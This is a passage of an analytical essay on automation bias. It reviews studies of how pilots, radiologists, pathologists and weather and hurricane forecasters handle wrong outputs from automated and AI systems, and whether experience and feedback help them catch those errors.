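These experiments could make pilots look worse than they are. They all stage failures that hardly ever happen, a simulated crash kills nobody, and some of the simulators lacked normal protections. Durieux and colleagues removed backup systems and air traffic control, either of which might have exposed the false position. The Delft pilots flew a type of cockpit they did not use at work.

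Other features of the simulator studies probably make pilots look better. People in a simulator expect trouble, and experimenters pack several failures into a few hours, whereas a pilot on a real flight may have gone years without seeing the automation make a serious mistake. The artificial setting therefore biases the results in both directions, and the exact percentages should not be read as error rates for airline flying.

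Accident records mostly show crews who failed, because a crew that notices a false reading and corrects it may leave no more than a line in a maintenance log. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, illustrate this bias. According to Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, both happened because the crews could not overcome the effects of MCAS, an automated system that Boeing had added to make the aircraft handle like an older model. A faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

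The day before the first crash, the same aircraft developed the same kind of fault with a different crew. They switched off the electric motor that was moving the nose down and landed safely at their destination. Indonesia's accident investigators found that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, had helped them. Someone with no flying duties could give the problem full attention, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account.

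Rescues like this are good evidence that trained people make flying safer, and a reason not to remove them. They are weaker evidence that pilots catch confident errors. The crew could feel the aircraft pitching down against their wishes, so they could tell something was wrong without first suspecting the automation. In the false-fire experiment, the aircraft flew normally, and the evidence against the warning was the absence of other signs of fire, which a pilot would discover only by deciding to check.

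## Radiologists shown wrong AI readings

Radiologists are better placed than the pilots in the false-fire experiment, who could have found evidence against the warning only by deciding to look at the other gauges. A radiologist's job is to examine the image, so a wrong AI reading appears beside the evidence that contradicts it. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies mention the suggestion that a human reader and an AI tool could catch each other's errors, but add that recent studies cast doubt on it.

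### How radiologists find out they were wrong

Trainee radiologists read scans under supervisors who correct them. Later, much of their feedback comes from biopsies. If a radiologist sees something suspicious on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and doctors take a tissue sample, the laboratory can soon determine whether it was cancer, so radiologists learn about their false alarms fairly quickly.

Radiologists learn about the cancers they miss much later, if at all. Britain's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for breast screening every three years. A missed cancer may cause symptoms between screens or be found only at the next one. By then the radiologist has read many other mammograms.

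Screening programmes try to fill this gap. Two people read every NHS mammogram, and if they disagree, an arbitration process decides whether to call the woman back, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* explains. NHS readers also have to take part in PERFORMS, a quality-assurance scheme described in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. Each test set contains mammograms from 60 women. The organisers know which women had cancer, so readers get prompt feedback on cases that might otherwise take years to resolve. PERFORMS does roughly for mammography what the simulator does for flying, but it doesn't test how well people judge an AI's reading of a mammogram.

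Radiologists therefore learn more from ordinary practice about false alarms than about misses. If catching AI errors depends on feedback, they should be better at rejecting an AI's false alarms than at finding the cancers it misses.

### Twelve wrong suggestions in forty

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which helps doctors decide on the next step. The system suggested the right category for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and then a wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

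The table combines the accuracy figures with the group sizes and experience levels from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last column is calculated by applying each group's two rates to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over the last 40 |
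|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

A reader who copied every AI suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, which is better than the two less experienced groups and about the same as the most experienced group. The scoring is strict, because a reader who picks a neighbouring category gets no credit even if the patient's treatment would be the same. Still, the most experienced readers, who had practised for more than ten years, were wrong on over half of the mammograms with incorrect suggestions. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch said he had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers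 but found the effect on highly experienced ones surprising.

The inexperienced readers rated the system's accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, so it was sensible for them to defer to it. Doing so would also have improved their results over these 40 mammograms.

The experiment didn't test how the same radiologists would rate the same images without AI suggestions, a limitation its authors acknowledged. The correct suggestions may have helped them reach 80 per cent, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others. The difference between 80 and 20 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy.

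The AI was also simulated, so its errors may have been easier or harder to spot than a real system's. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the error rate of 30 per cent was far above that of systems in clinical use. No patient depended on the answers. As with the pilots' simulators, these conditions could have made the readers perform better or worse than they would in a clinic.

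A later study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan did include unaided reading. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, at least a month apart. The researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the AI's answer before giving their own, they followed 36.1 per cent of the shifted recommendations. The rate was 41.7 per cent for the least experienced and 30 per cent for the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

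Part of this may be largely unrelated to AI. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases, so a radiologist who follows a wrong AI might also have followed a wrong colleague.

### False alarms in brain scans

A study from Munich gives a more hopeful picture of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan both with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart, so the researchers could compare how the same person judged the same spot each time. The software raised at least one false alarm in ten of the scans.

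The three least experienced readers had less than a year of neuroradiology experience. Without the software, they rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly normal. With it, they gave that rating to seven. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software, compared with nine without it. Among three board-certified radiologists, "certainly normal" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance. Three board-certified neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without the software.

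Three people are too few to show that specialists are immune to wrong AI readings. The reference answers also came from two senior neuroradiologists looking at the same kind of scan, since only one patient had had the more definitive test. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a flagged spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. In a hospital, legal risk could therefore keep radiologists from acting on some of the expertise that the experiment measured.

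### Can ease of checking explain the difference?

The Munich specialists may have resisted the AI because its errors were easier to check. The software marked a spot on an artery, which a specialist could examine and recognise as something harmless, such as a loop in the vessel or the widened origin of a small branch. A BI-RADS category is a judgement about a whole image, and there may be no single feature that shows whether it is right. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most in tasks where clinicians can easily check its output, but treats this as an untested hypothesis.

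The two experiments differ in other ways too. Dratsch's "moderately experienced" readers had 13 months of mammography, while Kim's had five or more years in radiology. Dratsch counted exact categories, whereas Kim measured shifts in suspicion. Studies of other tasks help separate these explanations.

An AI's verdict on whether a bone is broken ought to be easy to check, since the reader can look for the break. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take such images and sometimes interpret them. Participants gave their own answer before seeing a heatmap, which marked the areas that influenced the AI, and then the AI's verdict with a confidence percentage. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. In one case it labelled an abnormal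 examination normal with 99.3 per cent confidence.

When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59 to 49.4 per cent and the qualified radiographers' fell from 68.6 to 64.3 per cent. These falls are small compared with the gaps in the mammogram experiment, as the checking explanation would predict. But participants had already committed to an answer, which probably made them less likely to change it. Many also took part on their phones, and overall participants were right only about half the time before seeing any AI feedback, so some may not have seen the fractures clearly enough to check the AI's claims.

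Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, without images. Each description came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was reasonable, but in 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 per cent.

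The juniors and the senior residents had the same text and could check the estimate against it equally quickly. The senior residents knew what the described findings implied, so a low risk estimate alongside alarming findings looked wrong to them. Their trust in the AI's estimate dropped from the top of a five-point scale to the bottom when it was wrong, while the juniors' trust dropped only from four to three. So how easy an output is to check depends on the checker's knowledge as well as the task.

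This is some of the better evidence that training people to do a job also teaches them to catch errors in it. All the senior residents had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, but they had also spent more years in training overall, so the study can't show whether the rotation made the difference. The errors were also large, and a resident who spots an estimate that is 40 points off might accept one that is 15 points off. Pesapane's experienced readers often accepted errors of a single category.

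In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathologists to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, a figure that even experts can't confirm at a glance. The pathologists estimated it alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction. The AI improved their performance overall, but about 7 per cent of the time it turned a correct estimate into an incorrect one. Its prediction influenced the final answer nearly as much as the pathologist's own earlier estimate did.

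More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Time pressure did not lead pathologists to change more correct answers to wrong ones because of the AI, but it made those errors larger. The 7 per cent can't be compared with the mammogram results, because a case counted only if the pathologist's first answer was right.

How easy an AI's output is to check explains part of the pattern, but that depends on more than the task. Professional training seems to protect people from AI errors to the extent that it helps them recognize when an output is wrong.

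### Cancers the AI did not flag

In all these experiments, people had an explicit answer or a mark to question. When an AI overlooks a cancer, the reader has nothing specific to check and can catch the error only by searching the whole image as if the AI weren't there.

Computer-aided detection, an older generation of software, marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues reported in 2004 that readers detected 46 per cent of a set of cancers without the software, but only 21 per cent when they used it and it failed to mark them. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) summarises other research on such tools, which found that they helped radiologists detect fairly easy cancers but made them worse at detecting difficult ones. Radiologists relied on the software most when they were unsure.

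*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of similar size with modern AI. The study tracked the eye movements of ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share the readers detected fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

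The readers also looked at slightly fewer points in those images, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This fall of about 6 per cent seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers. Some may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency covers both people who look less and people who look without taking in what they see.

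The readers did better with the AI on the normal mammograms that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, takes this as a sign that radiologists are suitably sceptical of AI alarms. But the readers may have been following the AI on these images too, and happened to benefit because many of its alarms were mild. The system displayed every region that it scored at ten or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when working alone, but only two did so with the AI, perhaps because a score of 35 reassured them.

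The study has clear limits. It involved one company's software and ten readers with little previous experience with AI. They always used the AI in the second round, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test with AI errors. In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. RSNA reports that they were more accurate with AI than without it. The two results are compatible because AI can help readers on most images and harm them on the few where it misses something.

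These findings fit the prediction from feedback. Kim and colleagues report that aneurysm software typically detects 91.2 per cent of patients with aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5 per cent of those without, and that about 2 per cent of people have one. In 1,000 scans, such software would find about 18 patients with aneurysms, miss two and raise about 162 false alarms. A radiologist working with it would therefore get far more practice at rejecting false alarms than at catching misses, and would rarely learn of a miss. Kim's readers mostly trusted that the software had been tuned to catch everything, and the study did not test what they would do when it hadn't been. The Munich specialists' resistance to false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how well they would catch an aneurysm the software missed.

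### Whether years of experience predict who benefits

In most of these small studies, experienced people were less likely to accept wrong advice. Larger studies have instead examined whom AI helps overall. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who gained from the AI, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

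The beginners in Munich show how both results can be true. With the software they found every aneurysm, up from 69 per cent without it, but they also accepted more of its false alarms. Inexperienced people are helped more by good advice but also harmed more by bad advice, so the net effect depends on how often the software is right. A hospital that gave AI only to senior staff would avoid some errors but miss some of the largest improvements.

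Experienced readers can also make mistakes by relying too little on AI, which is called under-reliance. Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading.

More recent results are also mixed. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes a July 2026 study, published in the same journal a week after the eye-tracking study, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to breast specialists in the share of cancers they detected. Pesapane argues that the person reading beside the algorithm explains the difference between the two studies, and wants residents to learn how an AI fails in their own department. One suggestion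 is to write a line about every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year the department has a record of the AI's weaknesses. If somebody later added how each case turned out, the record would provide some of the feedback on overrides that daily practice lacks. It would still omit cancers that both the reader and the AI missed.

### Reading first, and asking for reasons

Pesapane also advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, a plausible idea that his team's experiment does little to support. Radiologists who had already reached a correct answer changed it to match a wrong AI recommendation in 33.9 per cent of cases. The rate of following the AI was only slightly higher, at 36.1 per cent, when radiologists saw its answer first.

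Ten residents in Romania were steadier, changing their earlier category in only 9.7 per cent of readings when they saw it next to the AI's output (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*). Their agreement with experts improved modestly, but no group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

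Another common proposal is to have the AI show its reasons. In Milan, heatmaps roughly halved how often radiologists followed wrong recommendations, to 17.8 per cent, although the heatmap session came last, when the readers had had more practice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found much less benefit when they gave 92 radiologists 15 mammography cases with various combinations of heatmaps and numerical explanations. They also showed some of the radiologists videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI, but readers in every group tended to follow the suggestions, right or wrong. Among Rainey's students, accuracy on abnormal X-rays fell from 63.3 to 50.7 per cent after they saw the heatmap. A heatmap marks the areas the AI relied on, so it can direct a reader to the wrong part of the image when the AI is wrong.

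In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

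| Form of the advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Correct diagnoses that they followed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| List of five possibilities | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct, and for the list they refer to the top diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, but the figures support that only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with full reasoning as with hardly any. The reasoning made them more likely to accept correct diagnoses, and GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80 per cent of cases compared with 75. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were equally right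 or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared.

The result for the list is more striking, because doctors learn to compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses falsely seems complete, so the reader stops thinking of others. A list can thus make a confident error harder to catch, even though it looks more cautious than a single answer.

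General knowledge of AI doesn't reliably protect physicians either. Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong AI suggestions still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

### Screening with AI in practice

Experiments with many AI errors show how people handle them, but not whether AI makes a screening programme better or worse. The best evidence on that is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 per cent of examinations in the AI arm went to a single reader with AI support.

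Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. AI support also cut the screen-reading workload by 44 per cent. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, are the most relevant measure for oversight. If readers had become careless about cancers that the AI missed, the number of interval cancers should have risen. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the other, which showed that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure. A German study of 463,094 women in routine screening also found that screening with AI detected more cancers, 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7, without calling more women back.

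These results are compatible with those of the eye-tracking study. Suppose an AI misses ten of every 100 cancers, and its readers then find 39 per cent of those ten instead of 71 per cent. They miss about three more cancers. If the AI helps them find more than three extra cancers among the 90 it flags, the women they screen are better off overall. In the NHS study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI detected 25 per cent of the cancers that would otherwise have come to light between screens or at the next one, which suggests where the gains might come from.

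MASAI therefore supports using AI in screening, but it doesn't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. A programme can improve because the AI is good, even if radiologists rarely correct it. The trial also tested one system in one country and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Pesapane notes that earlier computer-aided detection tools won approval and insurance payments in the United States before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. The current evidence is much stronger, because those tools had not first been through a randomised trial on the scale of MASAI.

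### Skill after a period with AI

Radiologists need their unaided skill to find what an AI has missed, so it matters whether they keep that skill when they use AI regularly. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent.

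Budzyń and colleagues studied how experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after it had become part of their routine. According to Sánchez's summary, the 19 doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after. The detection rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

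The study did not randomise anyone and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, and the season or another change at the centres may have contributed. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last. Even if the decline is real, the doctors may have kept their ability to recognise an adenoma but searched less carefully after getting used to AI help. Practice without AI might restore careful searching fairly quickly, whereas lost knowledge would need retraining.

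## Weather forecasters correcting computer forecasts

Weather forecasters have worked with imperfect computer forecasts for decades, and they nearly always learn whether a forecast was right, usually within hours or days. Hogarth's standard example of a kind learning environment was a meteorologist's. Radiologists, by contrast, may never hear about a cancer that both they and the AI missed. If practice and prompt feedback are enough to teach people to catch a machine's errors, forecasters should be able to do it.

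Forecasters can learn whether they were right to override the computer because a forecast, unlike a diagnosis, doesn't change what happens next. If the computer predicts 20 degrees and the forecaster issues 25 instead, anyone can later compare both numbers with the measured temperature.

### Guidance, edits and scores

Forecasters call the computer output they start from "guidance". Traditional models use physical equations to predict how the atmosphere will change from its current state. Each model makes recurring errors, so statistical programs compare its past forecasts with what happened and correct the new ones. Model Output Statistics, or MOS, is a long-established American program of this kind. Other programs combine an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from several models or several runs of one model.

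*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters at this US national centre used computer forecasts in 2012. For temperatures three to seven days ahead, the forecaster decided how much weight to give each model, a program blended them, and the forecaster could then edit the result at 448 places. For rain, forecasters compared the models with observations and drew the areas of rainfall by hand.

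The National Hurricane Center predicts each storm's position and strongest winds every six hours, for up to five days ahead. Its forecasters have three hours for each forecast. The main American model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), takes about four hours, so they use its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position. After the season, the centre works out each storm's actual path and strength and scores every forecast against them.

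Some storms are easier to predict than others, so the centre also compares its errors with those of a simple formula that knows only the storm's recent behaviour and what past storms did. If the formula's average error is *b* and the forecasters' is *f*, their skill in per cent is

100 × (*b* − *f*)/*b*.

In 2025, official forecasts of Atlantic storm positions three days ahead were wrong by 85.2 nautical miles on average, compared with 293.6 for the formula. The official forecasts had a skill of 71 per cent, meaning their average error was 71 per cent smaller than the formula's (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*).

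Comparing several models helps forecasters catch confident errors. If one model predicts that a hurricane will head out to sea and another predicts that it will pass over Jamaica, at least one is wrong, even if neither output contains any sign of doubt. Agreement is less informative, because the models start from mostly the same observations and can share a mistake, as with the cockpit displays that all showed the same wrong airspeed. Forecasters can check for this by laying satellite images over a model's starting picture of the atmosphere, as *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication* describes (Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues, 2022). A poor match gives them reason to distrust the forecast before they can compare it with the actual weather.

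### Better than single models, but not the best blend

Over two decades, the Weather Prediction Center's forecasters did 20 to 40 per cent better than two American models at predicting where at least an inch (25 mm) of rain would fall the next day. From 2008 to 2012, they did 5 to 15 per cent better than the stronger European model. Novak and colleagues measured this with the threat score. Of all the places where at least an inch was predicted or fell, the score is the share where both happened, so misses and false alarms both lower it.

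Some of this lead may come from timing. The forecasters issued their predictions five hours after the GFS output arrived and three hours after the European output, so they could use newer observations. Their yearly scores also closely tracked those of the American models, with correlations of about 0.9, which suggests that much of their long-term improvement came from better computer guidance.

The forecasters' lead disappeared when Novak and colleagues compared them with a better program, which combined several models, corrected the rainfall amounts and adjusted for terrain. Its output was ready about an hour before the human forecast. In 2012, it predicted an inch of rain as well as the forecasters did, both one and three days ahead. It also matched them at three inches, although people might be expected to be most useful in extreme weather.

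The temperature results were worse for the forecasters. Their predictions were more accurate than those of every uncorrected model, but five to seven days ahead, the corrected average of the European ensemble was more accurate still. That output was available nine hours before their final forecast, so they would have done better, on average, by copying it.

This comparison covered only two years and two kinds of weather, and Novak and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Still, it shows why the choice of benchmark matters, since a study that compared forecasters only with the raw models would have found that experts reliably improve on computers.

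More recently, Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Extreme Precipitation Forecasts at the Weather Prediction Center* that the centre's forecasts of extreme rain one to three days ahead improved overall between 2012 and 2024. They were best on the West Coast, where most extreme rain comes from atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air that forecasters can often predict days ahead. They were worst inland in summer, when storms are smaller and the centre often predicted too little rain. In *An Evaluation of WPC's Warm-Season Forecasts of Extreme Precipitation* (2025), a talk on data up to 2023, Diana Stovern said that skill in inland regions had stagnated or declined.

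Inland forecasters find out how much rain fell as quickly as coastal ones, so slow feedback can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the atmosphere gives fewer reliable signs of where a small summer storm will form. Kahneman and Klein's condition of validity requires such signs. The evaluation scored finished forecasts, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the forecasters and how much from their models.

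### When forecasters depart from the guidance

A forecaster who improves slightly on a model every day may never catch a serious error. Researchers have to look at individual edits to find out whether forecasters notice when the computer forecast is badly wrong.

Novak and colleagues examined forecasters' changes to MOS temperature forecasts for four to seven days ahead in 2012. Forecasters often made small changes, which reduced the error by about 5 per cent. They rarely changed the MOS figure by more than 8°F (4.4°C), but when they did, the change was usually in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15 per cent.

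This is some of the best evidence that professionals can override a machine selectively, but it has two gaps. MOS here corrected only the American model, and the forecasters could also see the European one, so some of them may have improved the forecast simply by moving it towards better guidance. The figures also cover only the changes forecasters made, so they don't show how many large errors forecasters left alone, which an employer would also want to know.

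Average scores can also favour the wrong kind of checker. *The Possible Future Role of Humans in Weather Forecasting* compares two hypothetical forecasters who start from real MOS temperature forecasts for 1993. Forecaster A adjusts the forecast by one degree in the right direction. Forecaster B leaves it alone whenever it is within ten degrees of the truth, and predicts the exact temperature on all other days. On a standard measure of error, A improves the forecasts by 17.4 per cent and B by 11.1 per cent. But B is more useful, because B removes every error large enough to cause real trouble, while a one-degree adjustment wouldn't change anyone's plans.

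This also matters for Novak's comparison, because forecasters who only matched the corrected guidance on average could still have prevented some of its worst failures. The average doesn't establish that they did, since they could also have fixed some large errors and introduced others.

### Snellman's warning and Bosart's

Leonard Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's western region, worried that forecasters were giving up their part of the work. His 1977 paper, *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, described forecasters who came to work, accepted the computer's output, put it into words and went home without using their knowledge of the weather. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

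Snellman thought managers encouraged forecasters to defer to the computer guidance. They usually criticised a forecaster who departed from it and was wrong, but seldom praised one who departed from it and was right. Prompt feedback about the weather doesn't help forecasters much if their managers discourage them from correcting the guidance.

His region tried to change this in December 1975. Every week, it sent its offices a table ranking them by how much they had improved on the computer's rain probabilities. That winter, the region's forecasters issued their most accurate rain forecasts up to then, and improved on the computer's guidance for the second and third forecast periods by more than ever before. The ranking rewarded offices for departing from the guidance only when they were right, so an office that rejected the computer's figures indiscriminately would have dropped down the table.

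The result comes from one winter, with no comparison group, and Snellman was promoting the scheme. Still, it suggests that forecasters could have done better all along but lacked a reason to try, in which case retraining them would have been the wrong remedy.

Snellman also reported forecasts for 16 airports from March to September 1976. When cloud dropped below 1,000 feet, forecasters had predicted it 28 per cent of the time and MOS only 11 per cent. These percentages leave out false alarms, and the Weather Service's scoring method rated forecasters and MOS about equally. Snellman objected that the method did not capture the differences that mattered most to aviation.

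In 2003, the meteorologist Lance Bosart warned that as automation increases, forecasters may lose the ability to recognise the critical occasions when they should depart from guidance, according to a summary by Novak and colleagues. Snellman's earlier warning had mostly described forecasters who stopped using their skill, rather than losing it.

The Weather Prediction Center's record gives some hope, since its forecasters nearly doubled their lead over the European rain model between 2008 and 2012. From their own experience, Novak and colleagues credit starting from the best available guidance and changing it only when confident. They also want forecasters to see promptly how they score against that guidance. Stuart, Market and colleagues (2006), in *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, likewise argue that forecasters need near-real-time feedback comparing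 their forecasts with the models'.

### Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind

In 2025, the National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its daily work. These models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change, instead of solving the physical equations. The most successful was a hurricane model from Google DeepMind.

The table compares the average errors of the official forecast and DeepMind's forecast in 2025, on occasions when both and the other main models were available. Each pair lists the official forecast's error first. Track errors are in nautical miles, and intensity errors, meaning errors in the storm's strongest winds, are in knots.

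| Hours ahead | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
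| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

DeepMind's model was better than the forecasters at predicting where a storm would go. In the Atlantic, its errors were 15 to 18 per cent smaller from one to three days ahead, though the forecasters did slightly better at five days. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage was greatest at four and five days, when its errors were more than a fifth smaller. On intensity, the forecasters did better than the model at every lead time in the eastern Pacific and about as well in the Atlantic.

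Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead on Atlantic tracks as slight. This is easier to understand on their skill scale, where a three-day error of 81.4 miles is a skill of 72 per cent and an error of 66.5 miles is a skill of 77 per cent. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) made the lead sound larger. It reported, from preliminary figures, that DeepMind had the top model for both track and intensity in both oceans and had beaten the official track forecasts. The final figures largely confirm this for track. For intensity in the eastern Pacific, however, HCCA, a program that combines several models and corrects their known biases, had smaller errors than DeepMind at every lead time.

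The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) seems to contradict the table. Hogsett advises the public to focus on the official forecast because it is the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". That fits the centre's Atlantic track record for 2023 to 2025, in which the official forecasts were as good as the best combinations of models and better than any single model with a full record. That comparison excludes DeepMind's model, which appeared only in June 2025. For 2025 tracks, Hogsett's statement is wrong at most lead times.

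The forecasters could consult DeepMind's output during the season, although some AI models did not always arrive in time. The table therefore shows how experts performed when they could weigh the best model against many others. For tracks, they would usually have done better to copy the best model, but nobody knew in June which of a dozen or so models that would be, and they were right not to follow just any of them. Their Atlantic track errors were smaller than those of HCCA, a good automatic method of combining models, at every lead time except five days.

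By 2026 forecasters had a season of evidence about DeepMind's hurricane model, but their track forecasts were still less accurate than the model's. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than those in the official forecasts. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the forecasters', and HCCA's were the most accurate.

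### Learning where a new model fails

Hurricane forecasters test a new model before they rely on it. Hogsett says that after a period of experiments with outside partners, forecasters gained experience with the AI models during the 2025 season and gradually began to use them. This gives them a chance to learn each model's faults rather than judge AI as a whole.

In 2025, the European centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but it badly underestimated the strength of storms. According to Local 10, its intensity forecasts were worse than those of a simple formula based on past storms. A forecaster who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were so good would have made a dangerous mistake. In August 2026, its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the previous season, but only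 for the single-run version. The ensemble that professionals prefer still had the fault, so forecasters had to know which version they were using.

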